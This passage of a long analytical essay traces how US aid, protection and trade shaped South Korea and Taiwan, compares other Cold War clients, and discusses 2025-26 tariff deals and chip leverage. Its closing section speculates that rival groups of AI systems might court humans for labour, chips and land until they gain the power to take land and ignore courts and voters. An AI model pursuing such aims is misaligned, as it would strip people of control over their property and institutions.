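Part of the difference was how much leverage the United States had over its clients. During the Second World War, Chiang's government got aid with few conditions by threatening to make a separate peace with Japan. After the government retreated to Taiwan, Gray writes, the State Department hoped for relations with Beijing, and the American military would not commit resources to the island. Only the American aid administration was still willing to pay, and it demanded reforms that Chiang had little choice but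 to accept. The Korean War soon made Taiwan valuable to the United States again, but by then the aid administration and Chiang's government had begun to work together.

Defeat had also changed what Chiang's officials wanted. Wu and Yeh (1978), in *Growth, Distribution, and Social Change*, write that the Nationalists blamed their loss partly on the support the Communists had won by promising land. On Taiwan, the Nationalists carried out the land reform they had long promised but never enforced on the mainland. Because they had lived through hyperinflation, they also considered stable prices as important as growth.

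The retreat also brought useful people to the island. Agricultural researchers from China's national research bureau moved there in 1949, and a small amount of American aid kept them employed. Staff trained for a huge country were now working on a small island, with farmers who were already organised and used to adopting new methods.

Comparing the two periods suggests that the conditions of American support mattered more than its amount. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those conditions, because Chiang's government was also out of the Communist army's reach on Taiwan.

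### The Philippines

The Philippines hosted large American bases, paid lower American tariffs than South Korea or Taiwan, and had no hostile army on its border. *The Role of Foreign Aid in Development* (Labs, 1997), a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, compares the Philippines' record with South Korea's. Labs thinks most experts in 1960 would have expected the Philippines to grow faster. It was richer then and had more natural resources, but by 1992 its GNP per head was only a third of South Korea's.

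Ferdinand Marcos ruled the Philippines for most of this period. Between 1966 and 1986 foreign governments and lenders gave or lent the country about $33 billion in 1997 dollars, yet GNP per head grew by only 0.8 percent a year. Foreign debt rose from 13 to 93 percent of GNP. More than $19 billion of capital left the country between 1962 and 1986. By official figures, poverty rose from 41 percent of the population in 1965 to 59 percent in 1985, although Labs warns that these figures are hard to reconcile with the growth of the 1970s.

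Marcos and Park both made themselves dictators in late 1972, and both borrowed abroad to expand industry. For much of the 1970s the Philippines' debt was about as large, relative to its economy, as South Korea's. Philippine GNP per head grew by a respectable 3 percent a year between 1973 and 1979, then fell by 3.3 percent a year between 1980 and 1986.

The two governments invested the money differently. Corruption under Park was common, but Labs finds that companies generally paid bribes on projects that had already been judged to make economic sense. In the Philippines, many projects were created so that people could steal from them. Marcos gave his friends monopolies, and one study estimated that such favours cost 10 percent or more of government revenue in the early 1980s. His government also kept the currency overvalued and protected firms from foreign competition, as Rhee's had done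 in the 1950s. His land reform left out landless workers and most plantations.

Labs argues that if foreign money kept Marcos in power, it harmed the Philippines' development. The United States gave aid partly to prevent a Communist takeover, and the aid succeeded by that standard, which did not require the Philippine economy to grow.

The Philippines is an imperfect test of heavy support because its aid was smaller relative to its economy. Spread over an average population of about 44 million in the Marcos years, $33 billion comes to roughly $37 per person a year, or about 3 percent of income, far below South Korea's share in the mid-1950s. But schooling cannot account for the gap in growth, since more than 80 percent of Filipinos could read in 1970. The burden of defence cannot account for it either, because it was heavier in South Korea.

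### North Korea

North Korea was a frontline state too, on the communist side. After the war the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe helped rebuild its factories and cities, and it kept its early economic lead over the South until around 1960. In 1961 it signed defence treaties with both Moscow and Beijing.

North Korea's growth then slowed. The South caught up, probably by the mid-1970s, when the North stopped paying its debts to Western banks. Soviet support ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, and a famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. In recent years South Korea's central bank has estimated the North's income per head at about a thirtieth of the South's.

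Most explanations of South Korea's success would also have predicted success in North Korea. The North had generous patrons, a dangerous enemy, the same colonial past, a thorough land reform and a government that could carry out its plans. But it differed in two large ways. Its economy was centrally planned, and its patrons were much poorer than the United States and had planned economies that bought goods by agreement. A southern shirt factory had to satisfy American shops or lose the order, while northern factories rarely had such customers.

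North Korea had a planned economy and also lacked rich customers, so we cannot tell how much each held it back. Having two rival patrons may also have made things worse. After the Soviet Union and China fell out around 1960, neither could press North Korea hard without pushing it towards the other, so its leaders could take help from both while ignoring their advice.

### Hong Kong and Singapore

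Hong Kong and Singapore became rich about as quickly as South Korea and Taiwan, with hardly any American aid. Both had protectors, but Hong Kong's British garrison could not have held off China's army for long. China chose to leave the colony alone, partly because it earned much of its foreign currency there.

Britain also defended Singapore, which became independent in 1965. British bases accounted for about a fifth of its economy. In January 1968 Britain announced that its forces would leave within a few years. Like Park a few years later, Singapore's government treated the loss of its protector as an economic emergency. It built up its own army and tried to attract foreign manufacturers.

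Both cities could also sell to rich countries. They generally faced the same American tariffs as South Korea and Taiwan, and Hong Kong's goods had preferential access to Britain until the early 1970s.

Hong Kong and Singapore prospered without a large aid programme, so one was not always necessary. But South Korea was harder to develop than a port city. Hong Kong and Singapore already had merchants, banks and shipping, and almost no countryside to support. After its war, South Korea may have needed aid just to reach where they started.

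### Aid and growth across many countries

Economists have tried to get beyond single cases by comparing dozens of countries. Their main difficulty is that aid and growth affect each other. If donors help countries in crisis, aid will look harmful even when it works, just as hospitals would look dangerous if we compared their patients with healthy people.

Clemens, Radelet and colleagues (2004), in *Counting Chickens When They Hatch*, think bad timing explains much of the disagreement among earlier studies. Many of these studies compared aid with growth in the same years, although a road takes time to raise output and a vaccination campaign may take decades. In a version revised in 2011, they reworked the three most influential studies, which had reached conflicting results. They kept the original data and equations but made three changes:

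- They compared growth with aid from the previous period.
- They looked at changes within each country, which removes fixed differences between countries, such as climate.
- They counted only aid that could plausibly raise growth within a few years, leaving out disaster relief, for example.

All three studies then produced similar results. When aid rose by 1 percent of GDP, growth per head typically rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points within several years. The effect varied greatly between countries, was negative in some, and weakened at high levels of aid.

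*The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) examines changes in aid caused by a rule. Since 1987 the World Bank's programme for poor countries has used an income limit, originally $580 per head, to decide which countries qualify. When a country rises above the limit, other donors tend to cut their aid too. Galiani and colleagues estimate that aid as a share of national income falls by about 59 percent. Because the limit is arbitrary, crossing it should affect growth only through aid.

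A study of 35 countries that crossed the limit between 1987 and 2010 found that an extra 1 percent of national income in aid raised growth per head by about 0.35 percentage points a year. Investment also seemed to rise by about half a percentage point of GDP, but that estimate was imprecise.

A temporary boom might push a country across the limit, and the slowdown afterwards would look like damage from losing aid. Galiani and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for earlier growth and each country's longer income trend. But every country in their sample had grown enough to cross the limit. As they acknowledge, such countries may have had better policies and less corruption than those that stayed below it, so the estimate may be too high for poor countries in general.

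The table applies both estimates to the aid South Korea and Taiwan received.

| | Economic aid (% of output) | Extra growth per year, Clemens and colleagues | Extra growth per year, Galiani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1950–67 | 4.6 | 0.5–0.9 points | 1.6 points |
| South Korea, mid-1950s | 10 | 1–2 points | 3.5 points |

For Taiwan, the higher figure is close to Liang's estimate that aid produced about a fifth of growth, and far below the four points that Jacoby's conclusion implies. South Korea's economy grew by 3.7 percent a year in 1953–60 and its population by nearly 3 percent, so either estimate suggests that income per head would hardly have risen without aid, which agrees with Krueger. Both estimates for South Korea are probably too high, because aid has diminishing returns.

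These calculations are rough because aid to a frontline state differs from ordinary aid. The patron may also send troops, open its market or demand a larger army, and the possible outcomes are more extreme. Aid that prevents a conquest could be worth far more than these estimates suggest, but South Vietnam was conquered despite receiving enormous sums.

### Do strategic motives make aid less useful?

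A donor that badly needs an ally cannot easily threaten to cut off aid, as Rhee understood. If this is generally true, aid should do less good when the donor gives it for strategic reasons.

Bearce and Tirone (2010), in *Foreign Aid Effectiveness and the Strategic Goals of Donor Governments*, tested this by comparing the Cold War with the years after it. They argue that aid raises growth by encouraging economic reform, and that Western governments could credibly demand reform only once they needed their clients less. They found that aid was associated with reform and promoted growth only after 1990. The results fit their explanation, but much else changed around 1990, including what governments everywhere believed about markets.

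Two studies suggest that aid was less favourable to democracy during the Cold War than afterwards. Dunning argues in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004) that Western threats to withhold aid from undemocratic African governments became more effective once the Soviet Union no longer competed for them. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, finds that aid made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War. Afterwards, undemocratic governments of special strategic importance could still use aid to resist change.

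These findings may not apply to South Korea and Taiwan. James Lee (2022), in *Foreign Aid, Development, and US Strategic Interests in the Cold War*, points out that the data used by Dunning and by Bearce and Tirone begin in 1975. By then many American aid programmes for allies had ended because they had succeeded. Studies whose data start in the 1970s therefore miss some of the best results of Cold War aid, which is another form of selection bias.

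James Lee looked for unconditional money in American economic aid from 1955 to 1970. The United States often sold surplus food abroad for local currency, then lent some of the proceeds to the recipient's government to spend as it liked. Across 1,067 yearly aid programmes, these loans averaged about 5 percent of economic aid. They made up a larger share of aid to neutral countries, such as India and Egypt, than of aid to American allies. Lee argues that Washington was trying to buy the friendship of neutral countries, while it already had that of its allies and wanted them to become stronger.

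This is good evidence that the United States wanted its allies to develop, but weaker evidence that it could make them do so. James Lee counts aid as conditional if the two governments had agreed what it was for, and agreeing on a purpose is much easier than getting a client to change its policies. Aid to Rhee also had agreed purposes, yet he refused for years to devalue.

*Buying Influence* offers one explanation for why aid succeeded in some countries and failed in others. Its premise is that aid helps only where the donor can credibly threaten to withhold it, which depends on how capable the recipient's state is. If so, the gap between what capable and weak states achieve with aid should be widest where the donor's strategic stake is largest. South Korea under Park and South Vietnam fit this prediction. Washington had a large stake in both, but it could delay a wheat shipment to Seoul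 without expecting the South Korean state to collapse.

### What the cases have in common

| Place | Patron's support | Capable state? | War on its own soil | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Very heavy | Yes, from the 1960s | 1950–53 | Rich |
| Taiwan | Heavy | Yes | None after 1949, apart from offshore islands | Rich |
| South Vietnam | Heaviest | No | Almost constant from about 1960 | Conquered in 1975 |
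| Philippines | Moderate | No | Local insurgencies | Slow growth |
| North Korea | Heavy, from the Communist bloc | Yes | 1950–53 | Early growth, then poverty |
| Hong Kong | Protection, little aid | Yes | None after 1945 | Rich |
| Singapore | Protection, little aid | Yes | None after 1945 | Rich |

The amount of support does not predict which places became rich. The place that received the largest programme was conquered, while two that received some of the smallest became rich. Whether a war ended or continued is a better guide. Both Koreas rebuilt after terrible destruction, but no place in the table grew rich during a long war at home.

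All four rich places had capable states, but North Korea had one too, so a capable state was not enough either. The "yes" beside South Korea is also uncertain, because scholars judge a state's ability partly by its results, and Rhee had much the same officials as Park.

The four rich places also exported heavily to rich countries. The Philippines could have done so but protected its home market, and North Korea had little chance to. On this evidence, a patron's most valuable help was probably letting clients sell to its consumers, but this helped only the clients that gave their firms a reason to export.

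We cannot tell from the table whether protection was necessary, because every place in it had a protector of some kind. To find out, we would need to include poor, threatened states that nobody defended, but such states may not last long enough to appear in growth statistics.

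## What did dependence cost, and who depends on whom now?

The growth figures leave out most of the harm that came with American protection. About 5,000 South Koreans died in Vietnam, and people in both South Korea and Taiwan lived for decades under governments they could not vote out, which Washington usually accepted.

### Dictatorships that Washington accepted

Taiwan was under martial law from May 1949 until July 1987. Military courts tried civilians, the government banned new parties, and legislators elected on the mainland in 1947–48 kept their seats until 1991. Estimates vary, but a common one is that the state prosecuted about 140,000 people for political offences and executed 3,000 to 4,000 of them. In September 1960, while American officials were praising Taiwan's economic reforms, police arrested Lei Chen, a magazine publisher who was helping to found an opposition party. A military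 court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and American aid continued.

In South Korea, American officials used food and money to push Park into holding an election in 1963. When he declared martial law in October 1972 and wrote a constitution that let him rule for life, the Nixon administration decided not to try to reverse it. By then Washington had little economic aid left to withhold, and Park still had troops in Vietnam. In April 1975 his government hanged eight men less than a day after the Supreme Court confirmed their sentences. A Seoul court cleared them in 2007.

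Repression also helped exporters, since both governments kept independent unions out of the factories. South Korean factory workers put in about 54 hours a week in the mid-1980s, among the longest hours in the world. Their wages had risen quickly for two decades, so they shared in the growth. But when the dictatorship gave way in 1987, workers held more than 3,700 strikes that year, and manufacturing wages then rose roughly 20 percent a year for two years. Those raises suggest employers could have paid more earlier.

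### Gwangju

The worst dispute over the American role concerns the southwestern city of Gwangju. After Park's assassination in October 1979, General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army. On 17 May 1980 he extended martial law to the whole country and arrested leading politicians. Students in Gwangju protested the next day, and paratroopers clubbed and bayoneted protesters and passers-by. Residents seized weapons and drove the troops out on 21 May, but the army retook the city on 27 May. Official counts list about 165 civilians dead and dozens more missing, but many Koreans believe the true death toll is much higher.

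An American general, John Wickham, headed the Combined Forces Command, which had operational control over much of the South Korean army. Many Koreans therefore concluded that the United States had approved the killings, and Chun's censored press encouraged this belief.

In a June 1989 statement, the State Department replied that the paratroopers were never under Wickham's command and that American officials had not known they were going to Gwangju. It acknowledged that Wickham and the ambassador, William Gleysteen, had agreed to the use of the 20th Division to retake the city. They had thought these regular troops, who had riot training, would be less brutal than the paratroopers.

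In 1996 the American journalist Tim Shorrock published declassified cables that made Washington look worse. Ten days before the killings, Gleysteen planned to tell Chun that the United States would not oppose using the army to back up the police if absolutely necessary. By 22 May, officials in Washington knew that many people had died. At a White House meeting that day, officials decided to support restoring order first and press for political change later.

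The records show that American officials put stability first before and after the massacre, but not that they planned it or knew of it in advance. They feared that North Korea would take advantage of the chaos, the same fear that had made it hard to threaten Rhee. In February 1981 President Reagan received Chun at the White House.

### Did American pressure help democracy later?

A military court had sentenced the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung to death, and Reagan's advisers offered Chun the visit in return for Kim's life. American leverage saved Kim, who became president in 1998, but the visit also made Chun, who had jailed him, look respectable.

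The better evidence for the American contribution comes from June 1987, when more than a million people joined protests for direct presidential elections and Chun prepared to send in the army. On 19 June the American ambassador, James Lilley, gave him a letter from Reagan urging restraint and warned that martial law could damage the alliance. Chun called off the mobilisation that afternoon. Ten days later his chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, accepted direct elections.

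The warning probably mattered, given its timing, but Chun had other reasons to hesitate. Seoul was due to host the Olympics in 1988, and office workers had joined the students in protest. A crackdown in 1987 would also have meant fighting protesters across the country against American advice, whereas in 1980 he had faced a single isolated city and the United States had put order first.

American pressure on Taiwan came more from Congress than from the White House. In October 1984, gangsters working for Taiwan's military intelligence murdered Henry Liu, a critical biographer of President Chiang Ching-kuo, at his home in California. Congress held hearings on the murder, and some members wanted to stop arms sales. Two years later Chiang let activists found an opposition party, although this was still illegal, and in 1987 he ended martial law. The United States no longer recognised his government,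 and he probably wanted Americans to see Taiwan as different from Communist China. But there would have been no opposition party without the Taiwanese activists who had spent years going to prison for organising.

### A patron can leave

Taiwan had good reason to worry about how it looked, because the United States had already left it once. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, secretly visited Beijing to seek China's help against the Soviet Union. That October the UN General Assembly voted 76 to 35 to give China's seat to Beijing. The United States had argued for letting Taiwan stay as well, but Kissinger was back in Beijing that week, and other governments could see that American policy was moving toward Beijing.

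On 15 December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would recognise Beijing from 1 January 1979 and end its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. Chiang Ching-kuo got a few hours' notice, in the middle of the night. Taiwan also lost its places in the IMF and the World Bank in 1980.

Taiwan had been a loyal client for nearly thirty years and had done nothing to cause this. Its value to the United States had depended on American hostility to China, so that value fell when Washington and Beijing found a common enemy.

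Congress limited the damage with the Taiwan Relations Act of April 1979, which passed by 339 to 50 in the House and 85 to 4 in the Senate. The act kept American law treating Taiwan much like a foreign state, and an officially private body, the American Institute in Taiwan, took over the embassy's work. The act says the United States will provide defensive arms, keep the capacity to resist force against Taiwan, and treat any such force as a matter of "grave concern". It does not oblige the United States to fight, an obligation the treaty had at least implied.

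Taiwan kept its access to the American market after losing American diplomatic recognition, and its sales to the United States roughly tripled in the 1980s. This may be because American importers and shoppers had their own reasons to keep the market open.

### The bombs neither country built

Fear of abandonment led both governments to try to build nuclear weapons, and dependence on the United States stopped them.

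Park's nuclear weapons programme grew out of the partial American withdrawal of 1971. His government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. After India tested a bomb in May 1974, American officials examined such purchases more closely and discovered that South Korea intended to build nuclear weapons. They pressed the suppliers, delayed a loan for a nuclear power station and warned Seoul that its whole relationship with the United States was at risk. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

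Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and bought a research reactor from Canada well suited to making plutonium. In 1977 American officials made it close its plutonium laboratory. Work resumed in secret in the 1980s, but Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was informing the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and within months the Americans made Taiwan shut down the reactor. Refusing would have been very hard, because nuclear power stations running on American-supplied fuel produced about half of the island's electricity.

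It is debatable whether South Korea and Taiwan were worse off for giving up their nuclear weapons programs. A Taiwanese bomb might have deterred China, or the program might have provoked an attack before the bomb was ready. South Korea kept its alliance and spent its money on other things. But both governments had to entrust a decision about their survival to a patron that had recently shown it could withdraw.

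The restrictions outlasted the programmes. The United States did not approve South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, or support a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and fuel reprocessing, until November 2025, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting with President Lee* (2025).

### From weak currencies to strong ones

In the 1950s American advisers pressed both governments to devalue their currencies. By the mid-1980s the Americans wanted those currencies to rise. Taiwan's trade surplus with the United States reached about $16 billion in 1987, roughly 15 percent of its GDP, and American manufacturers were complaining.

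The Taiwan dollar rose from about 40 to the US dollar in 1985 to 26 at the end of 1989. A factory with a $100 order received NT$4,000 at the old rate and NT$2,600 at the new one. Many shoe and toy makers therefore moved to China or Southeast Asia. The central bank let the currency rise slowly, so speculators brought money in and waited for it to rise further. Share prices rose about twelvefold in four years, then fell about 80 percent between February and October 1990. In October 1988 the US Treasury formally accused both Taiwan and South Korea of manipulating their currencies. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) carried a headline showing that Taiwan was on the Treasury's monitoring list again in July 2026.

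American negotiators also used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president punish foreign trade practices he considers unfair. Under threat of tariffs, both countries opened their markets to American insurance, films, farm products and cigarettes, and had to allow the cigarettes to be advertised. The economists Frank Chaloupka and Adit Laixuthai later estimated that people in four Asian countries, including these two, smoked almost 10 percent more in 1991 than they would have otherwise.

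Some of these demands were good for consumers, who had been paying high prices for protected goods. A stronger currency was also overdue in countries with such large surpluses. But neither government could choose the pace, and what American officials considered sound policy had changed along with American interests.

### The bargains of 2025 and 2026

The United States now uses the same law to make much larger demands. In April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. That October, South Korea agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States in exchange for a tariff cut from 25 to 15 percent (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). Taiwan's rate fell from 20 to 15 percent under a January 2026 deal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

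Under the Taiwanese deal, Taiwan's companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and its government is to guarantee another $250 billion of credit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*.

| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | $200 billion for projects in strategic industries, $150 billion for shipbuilding | $250 billion of company investment, $250 billion of credit guarantees |
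| Total as share of 2025 national income (South Korea) or GDP (Taiwan) | about 18% | about 27% for the investment, and as much again for the guarantees |
| Agreed tariff ceiling | 15% | 15% |
| Extra tariff since July 2026 on goods covered | 12.5% | 10% |
| Proposed in November 2026 | up to 15% in all | 15% in all |
| Fallback if Washington is dissatisfied | 25% | 25% |

These are investments, so both countries should get something back, whereas most American aid was a gift. Even so, the money now goes in the other direction. In the mid-1950s, South Korea received economic aid worth about a tenth of its output each year. Now it may have to send up to $20 billion a year to the United States, about 1 percent of its income.

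South Korea's negotiators fought for that yearly limit because they feared running out of dollars. The full $350 billion equaled about four-fifths of the country's foreign currency reserves. President Lee Jae Myung warned in September 2025 that paying it in cash without safeguards could cause a crisis like the one in 1997, when South Korea needed an IMF rescue. South Korea can also ask to delay payments if they destabilize the won, although the United States promised only to consider such a request in good faith.

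South Korea also agreed to buy $25 billion of American weapons by 2030. It plans to provide $33 billion of support for the American forces on its soil and to raise defence spending to 3.5 percent of GDP. In the 1950s, the United States paid for most of South Korea's army.

### What the courts changed

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs, which both governments had bargained hard to reduce. Neither government withdrew its promises. Taiwanese scholars warned in Liberty Times in June that American officials could rebuild the tariffs under Section 301, which sets no upper limit on them. The ruling also left in place the tariffs under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which covers imports the president considers a threat to national security.

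In March the Trump administration opened two Section 301 investigations, one into imports made with forced labour and one into excess factory capacity. The first led to the tariffs that took effect in July. On 25 November 2026 American officials announced findings against 14 economies in the second. They will take written comments until 5 January 2027 and hold hearings from 25 January, so the tariff rates are not final.

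The US complaint against South Korea is about industrial plans and cheap loans from state banks. The United States tolerated these methods when South Korea used them in its heavy industry drive of the 1970s. South Korea's trade ministry replied that companies and market demand now determine what factories produce (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity*). Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, argues that the proposed tariffs will make the global problem of excess capacity harder to solve.

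Taiwan's government had not sent its trade agreement or investment memorandum to the legislature by late November. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun told reporters it would do so once the American procedure was over, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Waiting makes sense, because legislators can hardly judge the deal without knowing what tariff Taiwan would get in return. But rejecting the deal could lead to the 25 percent rate.

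South Korea has begun to pay, putting its first $2.4 billion towards a gas-fired power station in Encinal, Texas, that will supply AI data centres (Ko, 2026, *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists*). Trump still threatened to double tariffs unless South Korea also joined a $54 billion project to pipe and export natural gas from Alaska.

In late September the two governments announced the power station, a framework for eight nuclear reactors and a joint review of the Alaska project. The next day South Korea's industry minister protested that the White House had gone beyond what the two sides had agreed (Lee, 2026, *Korea protests US' unilateral announcement on Alaska LNG project*). Seoul says it will invest in Alaska only if the project makes commercial sense. In mid-October Trump was still describing a $50 billion Korean investment there as part of the deal (The Korea Times,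 2026, *Trump claims again Korea to invest in Alaska LNG project*). The power station costs $22.3 billion and the reactors up to $120 billion, so with Alaska the three projects would take nearly all of the $200 billion.

Whether the deal is good for South Korea depends largely on how much these projects earn. South Korea sold the United States about $120 billion of goods in 2025. If the general tariff applied to $100 billion of that, a cut of ten percentage points would save $10 billion a year, some of which American buyers would otherwise have paid. For that saving, South Korea could easily accept slightly low returns on investments of $20 billion a year. If the projects lost most of their money, paying the tariff would have been cheaper.

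### Why the AI industry needs both countries

The American position is weaker than these demands suggest, because the United States cannot build its AI data centres without chips from Taiwan and South Korea.

American companies such as Nvidia design most AI processors. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors and mounts them beside stacks of *high-bandwidth memory*, fast memory chips that feed them data. Two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of the stacks. A shortage of either processors or memory delays the finished product.

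TSMC earned about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in late 2025 and made around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. SK hynix and Samsung together had nearly four-fifths of the market for high-bandwidth memory and about two-thirds of the market for DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers. Micron, the only large American rival, had most of the rest, but it makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan.

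According to the Commerce Department, the US share of world chip fabrication fell from 37 percent in 1990 to under 10 percent in 2024. Money alone will not reverse this quickly. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, and the plant began volume production only at the end of 2024.

Something similar has happened with ships. The United States builds well under 1 percent of the world's commercial tonnage and South Korea builds about a quarter, so American negotiators wanted $150 billion from South Korea for shipyards. Park promoted shipbuilding in the 1970s because he doubted the Americans would stay.

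But the dependence is mutual. TSMC needs American design software and manufacturing tools, and machines from the Netherlands and Japan. In May 2020 the United States barred chipmakers that used American technology from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei within months, although Huawei had provided about 14 percent of its revenue in 2019. Samsung and SK hynix also need American permission to send equipment to their factories in China.

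### Does the chip industry protect Taiwan?

Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised around 2000. The idea is that a war would cut off chips China also needs, and that the United States would have to defend the source of its own chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of its annual output. Taiwan had no such importance to the world economy in 1958, when it exported sugar and rice.

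Taiwan's chip factories probably give the United States more reason to defend the island than they give China to leave it alone. American export controls already deny China the best AI chips from Taiwan, so China has less to lose if the factories stop. A Chinese government that thought AI would decide its rivalry with the United States might see an advantage in stopping them. Leaders who regard Taiwan as part of their country may also accept huge economic losses to take it, much as Russia gave up most of its gas sales to Europe by invading Ukraine.

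The new trade deal moves some of the chip production that makes up the shield to the United States. The United States has not yet proposed the chip tariffs the deal prepares for, but chips and electronics make up more than 70 percent of what Taiwan sells to Americans (郭 2026, *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加*). The deal ties exemptions from those tariffs to construction in the United States. A Taiwanese company building an American plant for 10,000 wafers a month (the silicon discs on which chips are made) could import 25,000 a month duty-free during construction and 15,000 a month once the plant is finished. If the company then sold Americans only what it could supply duty-free, 10,000 of every 25,000 wafers, or 40 percent, would be American-made.

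Critics in Taiwan worry that the United States will care less about the island as American need for it declines. Under the earlier rule about threats, moving factories abroad lowers *L*, the patron's loss if the client falls, which weakens the reason to defend Taiwan and makes Taiwan easier to threaten. Taiwan's government has tried to slow the move by keeping the newest manufacturing methods at home, and in October 2025 it rejected an American suggestion that the two countries each make half of the chips Americans use.

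Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had made that suggestion and argued that it would keep Taiwan safer. He asked how the United States would get the chips it needed to fight for the island if almost all of them came from there. He has a point, since an army needs working supplies of electronics during a long war. But his argument concerns only whether the United States could defend Taiwan, not whether it would want to.

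Chipmaking will move to Arizona slowly and only in part. TSMC expects about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity to be there once all the plants it had announced by early 2025 are complete. If a war then stopped every factory in Taiwan, customers would lose about 70 percent of TSMC's most advanced supply, and the Arizona plants would lose the research and engineers they rely on. Taiwan's chipmaking would protect it less, but would still give some protection well into the 2030s.

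Taiwan also had American protection long before it had chips. Truman sent the Seventh Fleet in 1950 because of where the island was and who was threatening it. Those reasons still apply, but they did not stop the United States from breaking diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979. We can't know whether a chip industry as important as today's would have prevented the break, but it would have made it much harder for Carter to give Taiwan's president only a few hours' notice, as he did.

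### What each side can withhold

In 1963 American officials could change South Korean policy by holding back a little money and wheat, and Park had nothing that Americans needed to buy. By 2026 South Korea and Taiwan were making AI chips and memory that the United States needs and cannot quickly replace. That has probably helped to keep broad tariffs off their chips so far, but it has won them little on other goods. Japan, the European Union and Switzerland have the same proposed ceiling of 15 percent, even though none of them makes as many AI chips or as much AI memory.

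One reason is that chips are difficult to use as a threat. The factories belong to companies with shareholders all over the world, and their largest customers are American. Taiwan sold the United States almost $200 billion of goods in 2025, more than a fifth of its GDP, up from about a sixth in 1980. If Taiwan stopped the shipments, its own economy would suffer first, and it would hurt the one country likely to defend it. The United States, by contrast, can raise a tariff by ten points and lower it again the following month.

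The leverage also lasts only until the Americans have their own factories, which Taiwanese companies have agreed to help build. To keep it, Taiwan and South Korea have to stay ahead in the next generation of chips while the United States catches up on the current one.

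## Could humans grow rich as the clients of powerful AI systems?

South Korea and Taiwan have some leverage over the United States because they make chips that it cannot yet make itself. If powerful AI systems courted humans, the terms would likewise depend on what the AI systems needed from humans and for how long.

An *AI bloc* can mean a state or alliance whose power rests on leading AI and which offers other countries chips, models or data centres. Governments already make such offers. The term can also mean a group of AI systems that act together and seek human support for their own purposes. Nobody has yet seen AI systems seek such support, so any forecast of how that would go rests on theory and analogy.

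### Chips for Qatar

On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal sets security rules for the buildings and for remote use of the chips, requires checks on customers, and has American officials monitor compliance.

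In the 1950s the United States gave money to South Korea and Taiwan, whereas Qatar is paying tens of billions of dollars for these chips. The deal also follows a May 2025 agreement, worth at least $1.2 trillion by the department's count, that includes Qatari investment in the United States.

The United States can still withhold what it sells. A rule published four days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips exported to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies with American headquarters if they report their activities. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export control system. Chips arrive in batches and become outdated within a few years, so a supplier can hold back the next batch, much as American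 officials once held back instalments of aid.

Because both sides are human governments, the Korean and Taiwanese record applies to this case fairly directly. It raises the question of whether Qatari firms will learn to do something that foreigners will pay for. With American companies running two-thirds of the chips, Qatari firms may learn less than Korean mill owners did by spinning aid cotton themselves. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that Washington should run its AI exports as economic statecraft, instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. A patron with a strategy has more reason than a chip seller to care how the client fares, but also more reason to make demands.

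### What AI systems might want from humans

The United States got soldiers from its Asian clients, and territory close to its rivals. As the clients grew rich, they also became a showcase for its side in the Cold War. And whatever they gave the United States, they were not giving to the Soviet Union or China. Rival groups of AI systems might want roughly similar things. (An AI system "wants" something here if it acts as though it were pursuing a goal, whether or not it feels anything.)

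| What the United States got | What AI systems might want from humans | What could end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Labour, including construction, repairs and research | AI and robots that do the same work |
| Territory for bases | Chips, data centres, power stations and land | Automated factories that build the equipment, and the power to take the land |
| A showcase | Legal title and public consent | The power to ignore human courts and voters |
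| Denial of all this to its rivals | Denial of all this to rival AI systems | Victory over the rival, or a settlement with it |

Humans still supply all of these. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, but people still direct and check much of the work. Physical work depends on people even more, because robots cannot yet build and run a chip factory by themselves. Humans also own the computers, and their courts decide who may use them.

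Keeping a client away from a rival is the least secure reason for a patron to support it. Taiwan lost its defence treaty with the United States after Washington and Beijing aligned against the Soviet Union. If humans were valuable to one group of AI systems mainly because another group might recruit them, they could lose that value just as suddenly.

### The case for trade

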